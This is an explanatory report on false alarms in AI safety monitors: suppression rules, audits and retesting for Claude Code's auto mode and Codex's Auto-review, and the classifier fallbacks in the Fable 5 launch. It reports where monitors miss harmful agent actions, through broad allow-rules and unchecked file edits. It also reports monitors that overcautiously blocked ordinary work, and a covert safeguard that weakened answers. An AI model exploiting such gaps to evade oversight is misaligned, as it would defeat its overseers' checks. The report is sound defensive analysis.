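A simple calculation shows the difference between a test succeeding and failing. Suppose half the alerts are real, and a test succeeds for 70% of the real ones and, because of design mistakes, for 1% of the false ones. For 1,000 alerts, the counts would be:

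| | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test succeeds | 350 | 5 | 99% |
| Test fails | 150 | 495 | 23% |

A developer could act on the 355 successes with little further checking. Dismissing the 645 failures would remove nearly all the false alarms, but it would discard 150 real defects, 30% of all the real defects.

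## Suppressing alerts and checking what is lost

Once a team has decided that an alert is false, it doesn't want to see it again after the next scan. Suppression withholds alerts that match a rule, an exception or a record of past dismissals. It takes almost no resources to run, but a bad rule can stay in place for a long time because the team no longer sees the alerts that would reveal the mistake.

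### Lists of safe tools and commands

Some systems let certain actions through without checking them at all. Auto mode sorts an agent's actions in three steps:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text, run immediately. So do commands that the user has permitted in the settings.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

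According to Anthropic, most actions never reach the third step. The list of read-only tools is a fairly safe form of suppression. A read-only tool could open a file of passwords, but a shell command that sent the passwords elsewhere would still go to the classifier.

Users' own rules are riskier. A narrow rule might permit only one code formatter, but a broad one might permit every command that starts with "python", which lets the agent run any Python script. Rules that permit running a project's named scripts have the same problem, because a script's name doesn't show what it does.

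Auto mode suspends any rule it recognises as allowing arbitrary code to run, because otherwise the commands that can do the most damage would never reach the classifier. The suspended rules include those for all shell commands, for script interpreters such as Python, Node and Ruby, and for package managers' run commands. Narrow rules stay in force, and the broad ones apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic warns that its list of broad rules will never be complete.

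Users often write broad rules. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule permitting some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% permitted every shell command and another 43% permitted an interpreter. These appear to be shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that removed most of the protection. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of internal users let Codex run any command starting with "python" outside its sandbox.

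These rules made more sense when the alternative was a prompt for every command. A user whose agent ran 1,000 Python commands a month would have had to answer 1,000 prompts. With auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4%, the same commands would produce about four false alarms. If one command were harmful, the classifier would have about an 83% chance of blocking it, based on its results on real cases of overreach. A blanket rule would avoid the four false alarms but also remove the classifier's chance to block the harmful command.

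### Exceptions, merged duplicates and muted rules

An exception keeps a rule in force but withholds the alert when a stated condition is met. Auto mode's default exceptions cover packages that the project already declares, standard login procedures and pushes to the branch the agent is working on. A push uploads code to a shared server, and this last exception is narrow because it covers only one destination. An exception for all pushes would also suppress the alert for one that published a company's private code. For the same reason, Anthropic has since made the classifier check whether a push is going to a public, private or trusted repository.

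Even a narrow exception can become wrong when the code changes. Suppose the team behind the brochure website suppresses file-path alerts on its download page because a helper function compares each name with the list of published brochures. Six months later, a developer rewrites the helper and leaves out the comparison. The scanner's alert is now correct, but the exception still suppresses it. A safer exception would record the comparison it depends on and expire when anyone edits those lines.

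Merging duplicates shortens the list without discarding any findings, as long as the merged alert keeps all the original alerts. Suppose 10 of a scanner's 100 alerts are real, and 40 of the false ones are copies of a single finding. Merging the copies leaves 61 alerts and raises precision from 10% to 16% without reducing recall.

Merging alerts is dangerous when they only look alike. Maring's *Reduce SAST false positives with agentic evaluation and Bits Memories* describes a code scanner from the software company Datadog (SAST, or static application security testing, is the security industry's term for static analysis). In Maring's example, a function fetches any web address it receives, which could let an attacker use the company's server to reach private systems. The function is safe if every part of the program that calls it first checks the address against an approved list.

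A scanner might merge twelve similar alerts into one even though only eleven of the twelve callers make that comparison. A reviewer who opens two or three of the callers, finds the comparison and dismisses the merged alert then misses a real vulnerability. The grouped alerts that Sun and colleagues studied had the same weakness. OpenAI advises users to review the check for duplicates before Codex files a finding in an issue tracker.

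Muting turns off a whole rule. If a rule raises 500 alerts a month and two are real, muting it removes 498 false alarms but loses both real alerts. That may be acceptable for a rule about untidy code but not for one about leaked passwords. If 400 of the 500 alerts concern test code that never runs on the live site, and both real alerts concern other code, muting the rule only for test code would remove 80% of the alerts and keep both real ones.

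Muting a rule barely changes the overall figures. If all the rules together produce 200 real alerts a month and the muted rule produced two of them, the total falls by 1%, but the team no longer detects that kind of flaw at all. Developers should therefore measure recall separately for each kind of flaw before and after muting a rule.

### Reusing past dismissals

Datadog's scanner can also use a team's earlier decisions. When a developer reports an alert as false, a feature called Bits Memories stores the report under the rule that raised it. A language model reads the stored reports when it judges later alerts from the same rule, in any of the organisation's repositories. Teams can add notes, for example that all requests pass through a shared login check.

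Maring describes the memories as "evidence, not a suppression list". The model still examines the code behind each new alert and is meant to rely on the current evidence if the pattern differs from past cases. A fixed suppression list would silence the alert without any check of the code.

Even so, a wrong dismissal could spread. The following sequence is hypothetical:

1. A developer sees an alert about the function that fetches web addresses. She finds a caller that compares the address with the approved list, overlooks another that doesn't, and reports the alert as false.
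2. The system stores her report.
3. The rule flags a similar function in another repository. The model finds her report, judges that the pattern matches and labels the new alert as probably false.
4. The second team hides probable false alarms, so nobody checks the label. Or someone glances at it, agrees and files another report.

The next alert has two reports against it, but both come from the same mistake. The number of reports therefore overstates the evidence, as the number of reviewers did in Agarwal's OpenSSL case, where ten agents shared one wrong assumption.

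Reviewing each alert separately would limit the damage from a mistaken report. Suppose three other repositories have the same real flaw, and a developer who reviews such an alert without help wrongly dismisses it 10% of the time. Three separate reviews would miss 0.3 flaws on average, whereas the organisation would miss all three if the model followed the mistaken report each time.

How often this happens is unknown, because Maring gives no error rates for the feature. The risk would be lower if each report had to name the guard that made the alert false, because the model could then check the new code for the same guard. Reports could also expire, and the system could show people a small random share of alerts regardless of what the memory contains.

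Codex's reviewer has a similar safeguard. A change to its source code, *Add guardian follow-up reminder*, has it treat its earlier reviews "as context, not binding precedent".

### Auditing the suppressed alerts

A team can estimate how many real problems it has missed by suppressing alerts if it keeps the suppressed alerts and reviews a random sample of them. Maring and Qian report in *Using LLMs to filter out false positives from static code analysis* that Datadog's scanner keeps probable false alarms available with the model's explanation, so that developers can reopen one and correct the verdict.

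The audit has four steps:

1. The team stores every suppressed alert with the rule, exception or memory that suppressed it.
2. It draws a random sample and mixes in some alerts that it did show, so that reviewers can't assume that everything in front of them is false.
3. Reviewers judge each alert from the code, without seeing why the system suppressed it.
4. The team multiplies the share of real alerts in the suppressed sample by the total number suppressed.

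Suppose a system suppressed 10,000 alerts, and 3 of a random sample of 300 turn out to be real. That 1% rate implies about 100 real alerts among the 10,000. The 95% confidence interval is wide because the estimate depends on only three real alerts. If the system also showed developers 200 real alerts, the results are as follows.

| | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts suppressed | 100 | about 20 to 290 |
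| Share of real alerts kept | 67% | 41% to 91% |
| False alarms removed per real alert lost | 99 | 33 to about 500 |

The share kept is 200 ÷ (200 + 100), or about two thirds. Whether the figures in the last row justify suppression depends on the cost of each kind of error. At the earlier prices of $5 for a false alarm and $5,000 for a miss, suppression would have to remove at least 1,000 false alarms for each real alert it lost. Even the favourable end of the range is well below that, so the team should narrow its suppression rules without waiting for a larger sample. If a miss cost only $100, a ratio of 20 would be enough, and the whole range would favour suppression.

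Reviewers' mistakes can matter as much as sampling error. A reviewer who wrongly judges 1% of false alarms to be real would report about three real alerts in 300 even if suppression had lost none. A second person should therefore recheck each alert that the first reviewer judges to be real. If reviewers overlook half of the real alerts, the true loss is twice the estimate.

The team should also record which rule suppressed each real alert. Suppose 9,500 of the 10,000 suppressed alerts come from old rules and 500 from a new exception. A random sample of 300 would contain about 15 from the exception. If all three real alerts in the sample are among those 15, roughly a fifth of the alerts the exception suppresses may be real, and the team should suspend it while reviewing more of them. With no real alerts among the other 285, the old rules would look much safer, though they could still be suppressing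 up to about 100 real alerts.

If a team samples 300 of 10,000 suppressed alerts and finds no real ones, it can't conclude that suppression lost none. By the rule of three, the true share of real alerts among those suppressed is probably below 1%, so the system may have suppressed up to about 100. If the system showed 200 real alerts, the team could claim only that it had probably kept at least two thirds of all real alerts. To claim that suppression had lost no more than about 10, the team would need to review about 2,600 suppressed alerts without finding a real one. At ten minutes each, that would take over 400 hours, compared with 50 hours for the sample of 300.

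The audit also can't detect harm that the monitor never flagged, because such harm produced no alert to suppress. In the example, the monitor raised about 300 real alerts, and developers saw 200 of them. The audit would give the same result whether the monitor had flagged 90% of all harmful items or only half. At 90%, there were about 333 harmful items in total, and developers saw 60% of them. At half, there were 600, and developers saw 33%.

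The same gap affects lists of safe tools and commands. When a rule lets a command run without a check, the monitor never reads it, so there is no suppressed alert to sample. The team has to sample the permitted commands themselves. It could run the monitor on many of these commands from the logs, then have people review everything it flags and a random sample of the rest. Many of auto mode's misses in the stress test by Ji and colleagues were file edits that were allowed without a check, and an audit of suppressed alerts would have found none of them.

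### Retesting after every change

An audit covers one past period, and its results can go out of date as soon as developers change the monitor's prompt, model or list of exceptions. Developers therefore need a test they can repeat before each release. The test needs both harmless and unsafe items, because a change often improves the results on one set and worsens them on the other. Maring and Qian report that when Datadog's engineers wrote prompts for their filter, prompts tuned to remove false alarms risked missing real flaws, while prompts tuned to catch real flaws let more false alarms through. The engineers chose a compromise, but Maring and Qian don't give its error rates.

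Developers should test each version of a monitor on the same items so that they can compare verdicts item by item. Suppose the old version flags 40 of 10,000 harmless commands and the new one flags 60. If the developers had tested the versions on separate samples, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 20 times. On the same commands, they might see that the new version stopped flagging 10 and started flagging 30 others. If the change had no real effect, a split that uneven would occur about once in 450 times. The developers can also read the 30 new false alarms and see what they have in common.

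If developers keep fixing the failures they see in a test, the monitor will eventually do well on that test and less well elsewhere. Some test items therefore have to stay hidden from the people changing the monitor. Once someone has used a hidden item to improve the monitor, developers have to treat it as a known item and add a new hidden one.

Apollo Research's work on auto mode followed this pattern. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks came from three datasets, covering broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of successful attacks. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the code repository and how the user's data should be handled. Apollo retested it on a separate set that Anthropic never had access to.

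On the hidden set, auto mode recovered about half of its earlier misses and lost about 2% of its earlier catches. Across the shared and hidden sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The two kinds of change combine as follows:

New miss rate = old miss rate × (1 − share recovered) + (1 − old miss rate) × share lost

Anthropic doesn't give the old miss rate for the hidden set alone. If it was also 12%, the formula gives 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02, or about 7.8%. That is close to the published 7%, so the improvement doesn't seem to come mainly from the attacks that Anthropic had seen. If auto mode had started with a miss rate below about 4%, losing 2% of the earlier catches would have outweighed recovering half of the misses.

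The 2% may have arisen because the new information made some attacks look harmless, or because the model gave different verdicts by chance. If the classifier had only become stricter, it should still have caught every attack it caught before. Running the old version twice on the same attacks would show how many verdicts change by chance.

The bigger problem is that the published retest covers only attacks, and a merely stricter classifier would also have caught more of them. Rerunning the 10,000 harmless commands from the March tests would have shown whether the false positive rate was still 0.4%. The published results are also Anthropic's own account of work Apollo did for it.

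### The Codex reviewer's July 2026 update

An update to OpenAI's Auto-review, also known as Guardian, seems to have failed in the opposite way. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a blog article, reports that on 9 July 2026 Codex version 0.144.0 gave the reviewer a new prompt meant to improve its detection of dangerous actions. According to the article, the reviewer then classified ordinary pushes to private repositories as data leaks, publishing software packages as attacks on other developers, and routine password changes as theft.

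OpenAI withdrew the prompt four days later. According to the release note quoted in the article, version 0.144.2 restored the reviewer's previous policy, request format and tool behaviour "after rolling back a prompting regression".

The evidence for the reversal is better than the evidence for how much harm the update did. The quoted note doesn't describe what went wrong, and *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* doesn't give a false alarm rate or the number of affected users. For the blocked pushes, it cites the release notes of 9 July, which are unlikely to contain complaints about a version released that day. Most of the user reports it lists concern a different OpenAI filter, which screens conversations for signs of hacking.

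If the article's description is right, a small test on harmless items would have exposed the problem. OpenAI already had suitable test items, since Trębacz and colleagues had found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. At that rate, the old reviewer would deny about 9 of 1,000 such requests. If 50 of the 1,000 were pushes to private repositories and the new prompt denied them all, denials would rise to about 59. But a test set with no such pushes would have shown no change, so the harmless set needs examples of every common kind of command, with a separate result for each.

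No set of tests can guarantee that a new prompt will only improve a reviewer, as *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* argues, but tests are still useful if they catch large failures before users do.

Developers can find many of the remaining failures by running the new prompt silently beside the old one on live traffic. Suppose the two versions disagree on 100 of 10,000 requests. Labelling only those 100 is enough to choose between the versions, because both make the same errors on the rest. The labels will show which version raises more false alarms and which misses more harm, but they won't measure either version's overall error rate.

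Live counts can provide a further check after a release. OpenAI tracks Auto-review's rejection rate, how often users override it and which commands it flags most often, according to Trębacz and colleagues. On a busy service, a sudden rise in rejected pushes should be visible within hours. The counts would be less useful for detecting a rise in misses, because users don't override approvals they haven't noticed were wrong.

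Reverting a prompt also means missing any unsafe actions that only the new version caught. If a team has tested the new version on both unsafe and harmless actions, it may be able to keep part of the improvement. Suppose the new prompt catches 20 more of 1,000 unsafe actions but also flags 50 more of 1,000 harmless ones, and nearly all of those 50 are pushes to private repositories. The team could keep the prompt, add an exception for pushes to repositories that the user has listed as trusted, and rerun both tests to check that the exception removes the false alarms without losing the 20 catches.

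## Limiting the harm a false alarm does

Even a well-tested monitor will raise some false alarms, and the harm each one does depends on how the system responds. A warning might delay a user by a few seconds, while ending a session could waste a night's work. Milder responses therefore reduce the harm from false alarms without changing the monitor's error rates, but they also tend to prevent less harm when an alarm is correct.

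### Choosing a response

| Response | If the alert is false | If the alert is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | A brief distraction | The action may still go ahead |
| Ask a person | An interruption, or a long wait if nobody is there | The person may approve it anyway |
| Block one action | The agent has to try another way | The agent may find another harmful way |
| Use a less capable model | A weaker answer | The user gets only the help that model can give |
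| Refuse | No answer | The user has to rephrase or give up |
| End the session | Unfinished work | The harm stops, at least until the next session |

Auto mode combines several of these measures. It has a classifier that checks commands and a probe that scans files, web pages and other tool results for planted instructions. If the probe flags a result, Anthropic's system adds a warning but still passes the result to the agent, so a false alarm does little harm. If an attack misleads the agent despite the warning, the classifier may still block the resulting command.

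Asking a person works only if questions are rare and someone is there to answer them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype, built by an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent the rest to people on Slack. At that rate, a session of 200 actions would produce about 20 questions. The engineer later left an agent running in auto mode from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. A question at 11 p.m. could have stopped the agent until morning.

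The best response also depends on how likely the alert is to be correct. Let *p* be the probability that the flagged action is harmful, *C* the damage it would do, *r* the share of that damage the response prevents, and *h* the cost of responding to a harmless action:

Net benefit = *p* × *r* × *C* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

For an action that could do $5,000 of damage, the results might be as follows.

| Response | *h* | *r* | Net benefit if *p* = 1% | Net benefit if *p* = 50% |
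|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | $0.01 | 10% | $5 | $250 |
| Ask a person | $5 | 14% | $2 | $348 |
| Block one action | $0.10 | 90% | $45 | $2,250 |
| End the session | $50 | 100% | $0.50 | $2,475 |

The 14% is roughly the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, and the other inputs are invented. When harm is unlikely, blocking one action is by far the best choice, because a mistaken block only leads to a retry. Ending the session is better when the chance of harm is above about 9%.

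### Auto mode's retries and limits

At auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 checked actions averages 0.8 false blocks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. If every block ended the session, more than half of these sessions would stop early even when the agent did nothing wrong.

Anthropic avoids this by letting the agent continue:

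1. The agent receives the denial and the reason for it, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block.
2. The agent tries something else, which the classifier also checks if it needs checking.
3. After three denials in a row or 20 in total, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If the agent is running without a user interface, the program ends the run.

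A false alarm usually causes just one retry. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, although that figure doesn't show how much of the gain comes from retries.

The limits are meant to stop an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful. If errors were independent, the limits would almost never stop a harmless session, because three false blocks in a row would occur in only about one in 80,000 sessions of 200 actions.

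But a retry often resembles the command that auto mode just blocked, so it may trigger the same mistake. Suppose auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of first attempts and half of the retries that follow. One first attempt in 1,000 would lead to three false blocks in a row, and about 18% of sessions with 200 first attempts would reach the limit.

This also makes three denials in a row weaker evidence of harm. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 is the start of a persistent harmful effort, and auto mode has an 83% chance of blocking each try. If false alarms were independent, three denials in a row would mean a 99% chance of harm. With the related retries above, the chance is only 0.6%. Asking the user at that point is still reasonable, but automatically ending an unattended run would nearly always end harmless work.

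False alarms can also cluster in one kind of work. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, service restarts produced 13 of the 22 false alarms. Suppose 1,000 sessions contain 200 checked actions each. A false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce 800 false blocks, and if the errors were independent, about 550 sessions would have at least one. If all 800 instead fell in 20 sessions that involved restarts, the other 980 sessions would have none. Those 20 sessions would average 40 false blocks each, so they would typically reach the limit of 20 about halfway through. Auto mode would then be barely usable for people who mainly restart services, even though the overall rate is the same.

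### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations. Fable's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). If a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic expected these "fallbacks" in fewer than 5% of sessions and argued that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal.

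Anthropic said it set the classifiers to be cautious because Fable could find and exploit software vulnerabilities and help with advanced biology that might contribute to a weapon. The same request can also come from a researcher or an attacker. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology requests at launch, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

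Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the additional blocking a "safety margin". Anthropic designed the classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through and a minor jailbreak reaches only low-risk material. Many of Fable's false alarms therefore resulted from where Anthropic had set the boundary, and the classifier had worked as intended.

Users began to complain within hours. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology, and security specialists also reported many false alarms. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at a research institute in the Gates Foundation. He said essentially every session fell back on the first turn,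 including one where he typed only "hello!"

These are individual complaints, but they are compatible with Anthropic's 5% figure. If biologists accounted for 3% of sessions, and all of their sessions and 1% of everyone else's fell back, the overall rate would be about 4%. Independent tests also found large differences between kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports a fallback rate of 100% on the ProgramBench benchmark and different rates elsewhere.

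A block on "hello!" is harder to explain. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* notes that the classifiers read everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of past conversations. Something Famulare hadn't typed may have triggered the alert, although he reported that the session had no repository content.

The same practice can turn one false alarm into several. After a fallback, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The flagged message may then trigger another fallback if it is still in the conversation, so Anthropic recommends editing it before switching back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Developers who use Fable through the API, the interface for other companies' programs, have to set up a fallback themselves. Without one, a false alarm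 has the same effect as a refusal.

How much a fallback harms the user depends on the task. Biology requests now go to the newer Claude Opus 5. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced Fable's successor in September 2026, Opus 5 scored 56.6% on a test of difficult academic questions without tools, against 60.9% for Fable 5.1. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. A student with a harmless biology question may barely notice the change of model, but a scientist could lose much of the benefit of using Fable.

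### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable also had a safeguard against helping people build other advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 June that this safeguard intervened without notice. Fable still answered, but the safeguard used "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness". Anthropic estimated that these interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Such false alarms can do harm even if they are rare. A user who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, try another model or complain, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may act on it, for example by abandoning a good experiment because the code Fable wrote for it performs badly. Anthropic also loses a source of information about false alarms, because users can't report the ones they don't notice.

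Anthropic said it chose an invisible safeguard because it thought it could target one more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false alarms (quoted in Willison, 2026). It said attackers can probe a visible safeguard to learn how to get past it, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

Anthropic made the change the day after the launch. It told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason. By Anthropic's reasoning, the visible version may flag more harmless requests, but each false alarm does less damage because the user can respond to it.

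### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Anthropic's first update to the classifiers made false alarms more common. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

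Anthropic's own tests give reason to doubt how much the new classifier improved safety. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and Anthropic described the work involved as routine defence. An attacker the classifier blocked could therefore have got the same help elsewhere, while developers had to deal with the extra false alarms.

In August, Anthropic updated the biology classifier. The company rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, describing harmless uses in more detail, and asked experts to comment on them. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now reach Fable, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus.

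The announcement of Fable 5.1 describes the same improvement differently, as 85% fewer alerts on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both figures can be right only if professional research accounted for very few of the original fallbacks. If it accounted for 400 of 1,000 fallbacks, cutting the other 600 by 85% would leave 490, a total reduction of only 51%.

Fable 5.1 also brought new cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic claims that they block "60% fewer false positives", but later in the announcement it describes the 60% as a fall in interventions per Claude Code session. Part of that fall comes from a policy change that lets users ask Fable to look for vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. If that change accounted for half of the fall, better detection would have reduced interventions by only 30%.

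Neither announcement gives a miss rate. Anthropic checked that the new biology classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, and outside testers of Fable 5.1 found no critical jailbreak of its cybersecurity safeguards. Those checks make a large loss of protection seem less likely, but they don't show how many harmful requests now get through for each false alarm removed.

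### Access for verified professionals

A developer can also relax the safeguards for people it has vetted, because vetting provides evidence that the text of a request doesn't. Suppose attackers send 2% of flagged requests to analyse malicious software, but only 0.02% of those from verified security staff. The developer should then block the public's requests and allow the verified staff's, given the earlier threshold of about 0.1%.

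Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved security professionals models with fewer blocking classifiers. Ordinary users can review code for security, find vulnerabilities in their own source code and sort alerts, but the classifiers may interrupt work such as malware analysis. Anthropic still blocks ransomware development for everyone, including approved users, according to an email to an applicant that Fintable (2026) published. Approved users can report any remaining false alarms through a form, and Anthropic's staff review the blocks.

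The wait for approval varies widely. In July, Anthropic aimed to decide cybersecurity applications within two business days. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked one morning and was approved about three hours later. The newsletter suggests that successful applicants tend to have public work linked to a particular organisation, such as published vulnerabilities or conference talks. If so, the programme will be slower to help students and independent researchers, whose work may be just as legitimate.

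Biologists have waited much longer. When Fable launched in June, Anthropic expected some to join an access programme within weeks. By the launch of Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program. The programme offers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research, but only certain US organisations could use the model then. Most biologists still got an answer from Opus when a false alarm occurred.

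OpenAI has a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu, who enrolled in it, writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Anthropic's cybersecurity programme is similar. One user's comparison is not enough to tell whether OpenAI approves people faster, asks them for less or relaxes the same safeguards.

Identity checks are another burden. When Anthropic verifies a user's identity, an outside company, Persona, collects and holds an ID document and a selfie. Anthropic acknowledges that this is "a meaningful ask" and limits Persona to using the data for verification and fraud prevention. But a lack of identity checks can also harm users. The June export controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off every user because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time.

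Data retention may be the hardest condition for companies to accept. To watch for misuse, Anthropic requires it of everyone in the cybersecurity programme unless their organisation has an exemption. People who use the programme through the coding tool Cursor also lose zero data retention and Privacy Mode for requests to the verified models, according to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*. A security team's requests may contain details of flaws that its employer hasn't fixed yet, so storing those requests creates a risk of its own.

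Anthropic also began requiring that all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 be kept for 30 days, including traffic from users who had never applied for special access. It wants the records partly to identify false positives, which are hard to investigate once the conversation is gone. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* objects that this brings safety monitoring close to "potential government visibility". Anthropic promised to log staff access, delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases and not train models on it.

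Anthropic has since offered a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers will store the data in their own cloud accounts and, by default, do any human review themselves. Anthropic planned to introduce it in stages from autumn 2026 and, until then, to let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without data retention.
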